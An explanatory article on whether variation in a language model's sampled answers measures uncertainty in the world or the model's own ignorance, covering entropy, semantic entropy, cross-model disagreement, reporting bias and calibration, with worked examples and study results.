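# Does variation in a language model's sampled answers measure the world's uncertainty or the model's?

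## Sampled answers and the two kinds of uncertainty

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose someone asks a small model for the capital of Scotland ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. Eight replies name Edinburgh, some as "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and some as "It is Edinburgh", and the other two name Glasgow. The counts are hypothetical, but *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) uses this question and these replies to illustrate how chance alone can change a model's output.

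An eight-to-two split in a model's sampled answers sometimes reflects the model's own uncertainty. When a model doesn't know the answer to a hard question, its probabilities tend to spread over the candidate answers, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes, and its samples vary. But a model that knows the answer may also give several valid replies because the question is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which does not name the sport. And if the question is how a coin will land, a model that varied its answers would represent the coin better than one that always replied "heads".

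The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Nahum and colleagues suggest that when a question is ambiguous, a system should ask what the user meant or decline to answer. When the model lacks knowledge, the remedy is to hedge, use a tool such as a search engine, or, in the longer run, build a better model. None of these remedies helps with a coin toss, where the most anyone can do is state the odds.

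### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the question and what it has written so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers, called logits, can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

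p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the reply so far is "It is", and only three tokens can come next: Edinburgh with a logit of 3, Glasgow with 1 and Aberdeen with 0. The exponentials of the logits are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

A decoding procedure then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which in principle gives the same reply every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. The chosen token joins the text, the model computes fresh logits, and the process repeats until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

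p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the probability that a reply opens with "It" is 0.30, the probability that "is" comes next is 0.95, and the probability that "Edinburgh" follows is 0.844. The probability of the reply "It is Edinburgh" is the product of the three, about 0.24. Herbold and Lemmerich represent all the possible replies as a tree. The root is the empty text, each branch adds one token and has that token's probability, and one sample is one path from the root to a tip.

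Many replies give the same answer in different words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". Researchers therefore group replies by meaning. Some count two replies as equivalent when each entails the other, some ask a second language model to judge, and some measure how close the replies lie in a numerical representation of meaning. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies in its group. If "It is Edinburgh" has probability 0.24, the longer sentence has 0.45 and all other wordings together have 0.11, then the answer Edinburgh has probability 0.80. The *answer distribution* is the share of sampled responses that give each answer, with different wordings counted together. The same method applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their replies are much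 longer, and the probability of an answer is the sum over every line of reasoning that ends in it.

An answer distribution depends partly on how the analyst groups the answers, such as whether "Edinborough" counts as Edinburgh. Ten identical answers are also weak evidence that the model would always give that answer. A model that answers Edinburgh with 80% probability will still do so ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and one that gives that answer with 95% probability will do so about 60% of the time.

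### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

*Variation* means how far the answer distribution is from putting everything on one answer. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. For a distribution p over answers a, with natural logarithms,

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

and the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one answer takes everything, and ln k when k answers are equally likely. An eight-to-two split has an entropy of 0.50 nats and an even split between two answers has ln 2, or 0.69. Semantic entropy, a well-known measure of a model's uncertainty, is this quantity after the grouping by meaning.

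Entropy describes one distribution on its own. To judge how good a model's distribution is, one needs a second distribution to hold it against. Let p* be the true distribution of outcomes and p the model's. The cross-entropy,

cross-entropy(p*, p) = −Σ p*(a) ln p(a)

is the average surprise of a predictor who uses p while the outcomes come from p*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

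KL(p*‖p) = Σ p*(a) ln [p*(a) / p(a)]

and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Since ln p equals ln p* minus ln (p*/p), the three quantities fit together:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

A bag holds seven red marbles and three blue ones. Someone draws a marble without looking, and a model predicts its colour. p* is 0.7 for red and 0.3 for blue. The table gives each term, in nats, for four possible models.

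| Model's probability of red | H(p*) | KL(p*‖p) | Cross-entropy | Model's own entropy, H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.339 | 0.950 | 0.611 |

No change to the model can affect H(p*), which depends only on the bag, but a better model would shrink the KL term, which measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the bag's. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces the reading of these terms as irreducible and reducible uncertainty back at least to Kull and Flach in 2015. It also shows that the same split into an entropy and a divergence holds for any scoring rule under which reporting one's probabilities honestly is the single best policy, not just the logarithmic rule.

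Samples estimate the last column, which does not appear in the identity. The model at 0.9 varies too little for the bag, and the model at 0.5 varies too much. The model at 0.3 varies by exactly the right amount but has the colours the wrong way round. So the amount of variation equals the uncertainty in the world when the model is right, but it can also do so when the model is wrong. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) criticise the machine-learning literature for repeatedly failing to distinguish a model's predictions from the process that generates the data.

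A confident error, a wrong answer that the model repeats in nearly every sample, is the hardest kind to detect from samples alone. The entropy of the model's answers is then close to zero, but the KL term is very large because the model assigned the correct answer almost no probability. Liang and colleagues show an example in which a small open model's samples on a maths question agree on a wrong answer.

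### Two coins

*Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even for a predictor who knows the true distribution of outcomes. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing that distribution, and better data or training could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might put 50% on each, as for the coin, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

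Suppose a gambler has two coins. The gambler knows that the first is fair. The second is bent, and the gambler knows that it lands on one side 90% of the time but has no idea which side. The gambler's best prediction for the next toss of either coin is 50% heads, so the total uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for both.

What differs is its make-up. The usual formula splits the total into the average entropy that would remain if one knew which coin one had, plus the information that the outcome would carry about the coin:

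H(outcome) = average of H(outcome | coin) + I(outcome; coin)

With the fair coin there is nothing left to learn, so all 0.693 nats are aleatoric. With the bent coin, a gambler who knew which way it was bent would still face a 90/10 toss, whose entropy of 0.325 nats is aleatoric. The remaining 0.368 nats are epistemic. In general, for a coin with a heads probability of either ε or 1 − ε, the epistemic part is ln 2 − h(ε), where h(ε) is the entropy of a toss with known bias ε (Young, 2026, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*). The earlier identity gives the same number, because the KL divergence from the coin's true 90/10 distribution to the gambler's 50/50 prediction is 0.368 nats whichever way the coin is bent.

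The predictions for the two coins differ only after a toss. If the fair coin comes up heads, the prediction for its next toss stays at 50%. If the bent coin comes up heads, the prediction rises to 82%, and after a second head it rises to 89%, close to the ceiling of 90%. Before any toss, though, the two predictions are the same. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman put it, averaging over the possible coins removes the distinction. A language model that answered heads in half its samples for each coin would have the same answer distribution for both. Drawing ten thousand samples instead of ten would only measure that distribution more exactly.

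### What counts as available information

Both definitions depend on what a predictor could find out, and people draw that line in different places. The uncertainty in a coin toss is aleatoric for someone who sees only the coin. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, note that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the landing better than chance. If that measurement is available, the uncertainty becomes epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example with data, in which two classes of objects overlap when the learner sees one feature of each object but can be separated when it sees a second. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this for dice, but says that some randomness in fundamental physics is part of the theory itself and not a result of coarse measurement.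 Few of the questions people ask a language model involve randomness of that kind.

The further measurement may be of a different kind from the data already collected. Young constructs a case in which a hidden fair coin flip fixes the correct label in one region, while all the training data come from another region, where the labels are unrelated coin flips. However much of this data the learner collects, its uncertainty about the unseen region stays at ln 2, but a single observation from that region removes all of it. The usual formula classes this uncertainty as wholly epistemic, yet it doesn't fit the usual definition of "epistemic" as uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young concludes that "reducible" has no meaning until one says which data the learner may collect. A rough everyday counterpart is a fact from a company's private files, which a language model can get from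 one document in the prompt but not from more web text.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue against applying the two categories to chatbots, mainly because the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty moves during a conversation. One of their examples is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. If the text of the conversation is held fixed, no improvement to the model can settle the date, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. Such ambiguities are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Min and colleagues, who found them in 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google queries. Researchers also disagree about how to label ambiguity. Nahum and colleagues treat it as aleatoric, whereas Nguyen-Hien and colleagues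 object that an earlier method classifies ambiguity as aleatoric even though the method is meant to reduce it with a clarifying question.

Kirchhof and colleagues find problems with the definitions even when no conversation is involved. In an extreme version of the bent coin example, the coin has either two heads or two tails. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how strongly the remaining hypotheses disagree would call it maximal, while those who count the remaining hypotheses would call it close to minimal, since only two are left. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They answer the objection that this is merely a fault of the estimators by citing Gruber and colleagues, who found that even in a simple linear model, the width of a prediction interval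 does not split into a sum of the two parts.

Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and blame its alleged failures on particular mathematical frameworks. Kirchhof and colleagues still accept the two terms for some purposes, such as choosing which training data to collect, provided they are defined exactly. Their argument seems strong against the idea that every uncertainty is inherently one or the other, but it is weaker once someone specifies what information is available. If that information is only the prompt as typed, even a perfect predictor can't tell which of the film's several release dates is meant, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. A model that is also unsure of the British date has some epistemic uncertainty as well.

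### Base models, post-training and calibration

AI assistants are trained in two stages. The first produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict the next token of its training text. For this stage, p* is the distribution of continuations in the text, which may not match the distribution of outcomes in the world. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant using demonstrations, preferences or rewards. This changes the next-token probabilities, so the distribution of answers to the same question can be quite different after post-training.

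*Calibration* is agreement between a model's probabilities, whether stated or sampled, and how often its answers are right over many questions. For example, if a model is calibrated, then among all the questions where 70% of its samples give the leading answer, that answer is right about 70% of the time. Calibration can't be checked on a single question, and it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster who gives every coin a 50% chance of heads is calibrated on both fair and bent coins, as long as equal numbers of bent coins favor heads and tails.

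### Four views of the variation

Some researchers treat variation in sampled answers as a sign of what the model does not know, so that the more the answers vary, the more likely an error is. Others think it reflects the spread of chance outcomes or people's opinions in the world, which a good model's answers should match. On the mixture view, both kinds of uncertainty contribute, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise classifies variability across sampling runs as "mixed uncertainty". A fourth view attributes the variation to decoding settings and training. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) partly support this view in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, where they call the division into two kinds of uncertainty too crude and trace variation to the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding process.

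## The view that variation shows what the model does not know

When a fact appears often in the training text, a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and its samples agree. When a fact is obscure, the model may have learned what kind of answer fits without learning which one is right. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from 2023, about the function of the stard10 protein, which transports lipids. Every reply sounded authoritative, but one gave the protein a role in cell migration, another in meiotic recombination and a third in lipid metabolism.

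Farquhar and colleagues call such answers confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. If most of a model's errors are of this kind, variation among its samples is a sign of missing knowledge, and anyone can measure that variation without knowing the right answer.

### How semantic entropy works

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to measure this kind of variation, and Farquhar and colleagues later refined it. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It replies "Canberra" twice, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice, "It's Sydney" once and "Melbourne" twice.

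1. **Sample.** The 2024 version draws ten replies at temperature 1. It also draws one reply at temperature 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and the researchers mark that reply right or wrong.
2. **Test for two-way entailment.** A second language model reads the question and two of the replies, and judges whether the first reply entails the second and whether the second entails the first. If both hold, the replies count as having the same meaning. One direction is not enough, because "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but "1998" does not entail "1 October 1998".
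3. **Cluster.** The first reply starts a group. The program compares each later reply with one member of every existing group, and adds it to a group if the two entail each other. A reply that matches no group starts a new one. The ten replies about Australia form three groups: five for Canberra, three for Sydney and two for Melbourne.
4. **Compute the entropy.** The program applies the usual entropy formula to the probabilities of the groups.

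If the model's token probabilities are available, they give the probability of each group. Otherwise, a discrete version uses each group's share of the samples, which Farquhar and colleagues found to work about as well. In the example, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats. Treating the six different wordings as six different answers would give 1.75 nats, of which 0.72 come from differences in phrasing. The table compares this case with three others.

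| Ten replies | Entropy over wordings (nats) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All Canberra, in three wordings (4, 3 and 3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| Five Canberra, three Sydney, two Melbourne | 1.75 | 1.03 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| All Sydney, in three wordings (4, 3 and 3) | 1.09 | 0 |

The program can group answers incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some replies gave the full date while one gave only the year. The program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Such mistakes seem fairly rare on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found the entailment test accurate in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

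### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on four base models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory, and about 8,000 from CoQA, which come with a passage to read. They sampled ten answers to each question.

On TriviaQA, the largest model's ten answers fell into 3.89 groups on average when it got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. On CoQA, where the passage contains the answer, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. The researchers measured how well semantic entropy predicts errors using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the maximum is 1. Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the groups gave 0.79 and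 0.66. A temperature of 0.5 worked best on TriviaQA, since lower temperatures produced too little diversity and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues ran broader experiments in 2024, testing six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. They withheld any supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average was 0.691 for entropy without the grouping by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true (a method called P(True)), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

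The classifier was trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers, so in principle it could have learned to detect any kind of error. Semantic entropy still performed better, so Farquhar and colleagues inferred that confabulations were one of the main kinds of error. The result is some evidence for this, but the classifier may simply have been weak.

They also extended the method to longer texts, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with little online coverage. A program split the biographies into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program averaged the semantic entropy across each claim's questions. This average separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly.

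### How the method ranks in later comparisons

Semantic entropy is no longer the best detector of errors, but it is still competitive. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) compared 16 methods in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.799 with Llama 3 8B and 0.813 with GPT-4o-mini, ranking fifth and sixth. It did worse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 0.699 and 0.735. The leader on TriviaQA, LARS, reached 0.861 and 0.852, but it needs labelled training examples. With GPT-4o-mini, asking the model to state its confidence as a number did slightly better than semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.836) and much worse on the maths problems (0.652).

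Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested twelve methods on Llama 2 7B and found that none was best overall. Methods that compare the meanings of samples usually performed adequately but were not always the best.

Two comparisons from 2026 also support this view, because the methods that did best in them rely on sampled answers. Ou and colleagues evaluated 21 methods on trivia, maths and programming. The best overall were Deg and EigV, which measure how similar the sampled answers are, whereas semantic entropy treats any two answers as either the same or different in meaning. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 methods on 539 questions that human annotators had checked to make sure each had a single right answer. It used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the answers with the highest uncertainty scores works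 no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if it removes errors as efficiently as possible. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 and came sixth. Semantic Density, which combines the meanings of the sampled answers with their token probabilities, came first with 0.644.

Many of the methods that now beat semantic entropy also use agreement among samples, so the particular formula matters less than that agreement. An AUROC of 0.8 still means that in one out of five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the method rates the right answer as more uncertain.

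### Confident errors

In the table above, ten replies of "Sydney" have the same semantic entropy as ten replies of "Canberra". *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports a real case from programming. The model Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that approached one problem in different ways, but all three left the final element out of a count. Because the programs behaved identically, their semantic entropy was zero.

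A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so a lack of variation does not show that it knows the answer. This is compatible with the claim that variation indicates ignorance, but it matters to anyone who uses variation as a warning, because they will trust the answers that don't vary. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. They regard this as a different mechanism that needs its own remedy. How much this limits the method depends on how often models are consistently wrong.

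Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and counted an error as self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. Semantic entropy detected these errors with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. The drop is partly due to the definition, since semantic entropy measures variation and these errors were selected for not varying. More worryingly, across nine Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, while the self-consistent ones stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors, but variation reveals a smaller share of them.

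In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples for each question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below the 52% error rate across all cases. On 28% of the questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong majority answer with high agreement.

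These figures probably overstate the problem in other settings. The questions are very hard, and GPT-4.1 answered them without a prompt to reason step by step. Ding also shuffled the options and found that some of the agreement came from a preference for a position in the list rather than for an answer. Prompting the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Yet *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning makes errors more consistent. Both findings can hold if reasoning removes many errors but makes the remaining ones more consistent.

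The type of question also matters. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around popular misconceptions. Wrong answers varied more than right ones, with an average entropy of 0.115 against 0.060, but the two distributions overlapped too much for the score to be useful.

A more recent model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did little better on questions about words with a special local meaning when it didn't have the definitions. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), disagreement among ten samples predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.616. The AUROC was 0.557 for common words with a new meaning, perhaps because the model kept using the usual one. Post-training may add to the problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.78 for semantic entropy on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones.

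### Adding disagreement between models

Supporters of the ignorance view can reply that one should also put the question to other models. If a model always answers "Sydney" because of a quirk of its training, a model from another developer may well answer "Canberra". Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B made consistently.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score on this idea. It needs a measure of similarity in meaning between two replies, which is 1 for replies that mean the same. There are three quantities:

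AU = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the model's own replies

TU = 1 − average similarity between the model's replies and the other models' replies

EU = TU − AU

AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty, EU for epistemic uncertainty and TU for total uncertainty. Suppose for simplicity that similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 for different cities. A model that always answers "Sydney" has an AU of 0. If four other models all answer "Canberra", its EU and TU are both 1, which reveals the confident error. If two of the four answer "Sydney" instead, TU falls to 0.5.

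The names fit awkwardly with the usual definitions. Nothing about Australia's capital is random, so a model whose answers vary between Canberra and Sydney lacks knowledge, yet the formula counts that variation as aleatoric. EU can even be negative. The model that split its answers five, three and two has an AU of 0.62. When it is compared with four models that always answer "Canberra", its TU is 0.5, so its EU is −0.12. TU can still work as an error detector, because the within-model term cancels out when AU and EU are added, leaving a measure of how much a model's answers differ from those of the other models.

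Hamidieh and colleagues tested the score on ten tasks with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared two replies from each of the five models with ten replies from one. TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score also helped in the cases the objection is about, since among the 5% of answers with the least variation within a model, the wrong ones had clearly higher EU than the right ones.

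The benefit was smaller for selective abstention, where a system declines to answer when its uncertainty is high. When the system declined the most uncertain 20% of questions, its accuracy on the rest was higher with TU than with AU on HotpotQA (69.2% against 66.2%) and TriviaQA (70.2% against 69.0%), but two points lower on TruthfulQA. Averaged over all abstention rates, however, TU gave a lower error rate on every dataset. Some of the gain may come from consulting a more knowledgeable model, since larger auxiliary models helped more on TriviaQA, but even one less than half the size of the model under test improved the AUROC.

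The score fails when the models share an error. If all four of the other models also answer "Sydney", TU is zero again. Shared errors are common on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option far more often than chance. The correlation was stronger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

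That 87% is not directly comparable with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, because the two figures have different denominators. The higher one covers only models that got the question wrong, while the lower one covers all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Multiple-choice questions also leave fewer ways to be wrong than open ones. The lower figure is more relevant to detecting errors, because even one dissenting model can flag a possible error. In the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, although a majority vote (84.3%) did worse than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model therefore disagreed with the majority on most of its errors, but the disagreement did not show which side was right. If more accurate models do share more of their errors, this remedy may weaken as models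 improve.

### One right answer per question

All these results assume that each question has one right answer. The true distribution then puts all its probability on that answer and has zero entropy, so any variation in the model's answers must come from the model. Comparing models also relies on this assumption. Hamidieh and colleagues saw smaller gains on tasks with several valid answers, where two models can disagree and both be right.

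One question in *Why Don't You Know?* is to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that can name both, and gives each half the time, has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, although every answer is correct. A model asked for the capital of Australia has the same semantic entropy if it answers Canberra half the time and, wrongly, Sydney the other half.

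## The view that variation reflects the world

The model that names each Civil War faction half the time doesn't lack knowledge, because both answers are correct. Supporters of the view that variation reflects the world consider such cases typical. They give two arguments, one about what training rewards and one based on a formula in Bayesian statistics.

### The argument from training loss

A base model's training loss is the cross-entropy between its training text and its predictions. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits this loss into the entropy of the data and the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. Training can't change the entropy of the data, so it can lower the loss only by bringing the model's distribution closer to the data's. An ideal base model would therefore vary exactly as much as its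 training text.

The argument makes more sense as a claim about the wider distribution that the training texts came from, which a good model approximates in new contexts too. It fails if taken literally as a claim about the texts themselves, because they are a finite set in which most long passages occur only once. After such a passage, the prediction with the lowest loss is the one token that followed, so a model that reached the minimum would recite its training text with no variation.

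The argument also covers only some kinds of training. Huang and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, has the same kind of target, with the examples replacing web text. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, the target is the model's own distribution restricted to the responses that earned a reward. That target changes as the model changes, so the argument applies much better to base models than to most assistants.

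### What text frequencies record

Even if a base model matched its training text perfectly, its variation would reflect the world only as well as the text does. The frequencies in that text depend on chance events, disagreement among writers, and how often people bother to mention something.

A hypothetical commuter train runs 1,000 times. It arrives on time 850 times, three minutes late 100 times and at least ten minutes late 50 times. The railway counts a train as late after five minutes, so by its standard this train is late 5% of the time. On each run, one passenger considers posting about it online. Half the passengers share the railway's standard and half count a train as late after one minute, so 50 of the 100 passengers whose train is three minutes behind would call it late. If every passenger posted, 100 of the 1,000 posts would call the train late. But people complain more readily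 than they praise. If everyone who thinks the train was late posts and only one in a hundred of the others does, 100 posts will say "late" and 9 will say "on time".

| Distribution | Share for "late" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals, by the railway's standard | 5% | 0.199 |
| Passengers' opinions of a train three minutes behind | 50% | 0.693 |
| Posts about the train | 92% | 0.285 |

A base model that fitted these posts perfectly would complete "The train was" with "late" 92% of the time. The entropy of its completions would be fairly close to that of the actual arrivals. But the train is nearly always punctual, so the model would nearly always be wrong, and more training on the same posts wouldn't help.

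Real text has a similar imbalance. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time" (368,922 times against 23,997), and "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed". They call this reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains that people write to communicate, and rarely need to say that someone is breathing. Text frequencies still carry some information about the world. The same work cites a study by Keller and Lapata in which the probabilities of common word pairs on the web had a rank correlation of 0.6 with people's judgments of the pairs' plausibility.

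Writers also get settled facts wrong. If 3% of the sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" end with "Sydney", an ideal base model gives Sydney a probability of 3%. That variation comes from the data, as the argument predicts, but it reflects the ignorance of some writers. A model's predictions can also follow how often names appear together rather than the facts. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name occurs most often with Chicago in the training text. If it occurred most often with Washington instead, the model's prediction would change to Washington.

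Real models don't simply copy these frequencies. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the pre-trained models of the time could partly make up for what people leave unsaid, and gave better estimates for common but rarely mentioned events. But they also overestimated very rare events, which made the existing bias worse.

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answer probabilities match frequencies in the world, using ten datasets on the US population's health, work, education, spending and other characteristics. One question was "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with the options yes and no. They took the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, averaged them over different orders of the options, and compared the result with a national drug survey.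 A score of 0 meant the model did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 meant its distribution was statistically indistinguishable from the real one.

The best models averaged 22 on questions that gave one characteristic of the person, such as age, and 17 on questions that gave two to five. When the researchers asked the models for the probability directly, the best averages rose to 41 and 33. These scores were still poor, since a baseline that gave the population average for everyone scored 46 on a subset of the harder questions.

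The wording may explain part of the gap between the two ways of asking, since the literal answer to the marijuana question is yes. The models were also small or old by current standards. Post-training probably wasn't the main problem, because base models and their instruction-tuned versions had broadly similar scores. The test can't show whether the training text lacked the right frequencies or the models failed to learn them.

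### Two conditions for entropy to equal real uncertainty

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) give two conditions for entropy to represent real uncertainty accurately. The model must have seen all possible responses, so that its training distribution matches the real one, and it must have fitted the training distribution exactly. They argue that neither condition holds.

The train example violates the condition on coverage because the text omits most punctual arrivals. Any question about events after the training data end also violates it.

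In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give a way to estimate how far models fall short of an exact fit. They prove that for a fully calibrated model, the average entropy of its predictions equals its loss. Any loss above the text's own entropy is then variation due to the model's ignorance. In an extreme case, a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions vary far more than they need to.

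On web text from August 2026, a base model with 9.7 billion parameters had a loss of 0.446 nats per byte, where a byte is roughly one character. Nobody knows the true entropy of such text, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a range of 0.260 to 0.334. If the base model is close to calibrated, as their tests suggest, between 25% and 42% of its average entropy comes from the model's ignorance. For a model with 14 million parameters, the share is at least 64%. The training-loss argument therefore becomes more accurate as models grow. But these are averages over every token of web text, including arbitrary choices of wording, and the share could be quite different for answers to factual questions.

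Ma and colleagues point out that small errors also compound over a long reply. If a model overestimates the probability of each token in a 20-token reply by 5%, it overestimates the probability of the whole reply by a factor of 2.65.

Their proposed remedy uses the logits, the raw numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 13, 11 and 10. Ma and colleagues think the lost information about the logits' overall size matters, since earlier work found higher logits on inputs that resemble a model's training data. Their score, semantic energy, groups replies by meaning as semantic entropy does, but then averages the negative logits of the tokens the model chose, so lower energy means more confidence.

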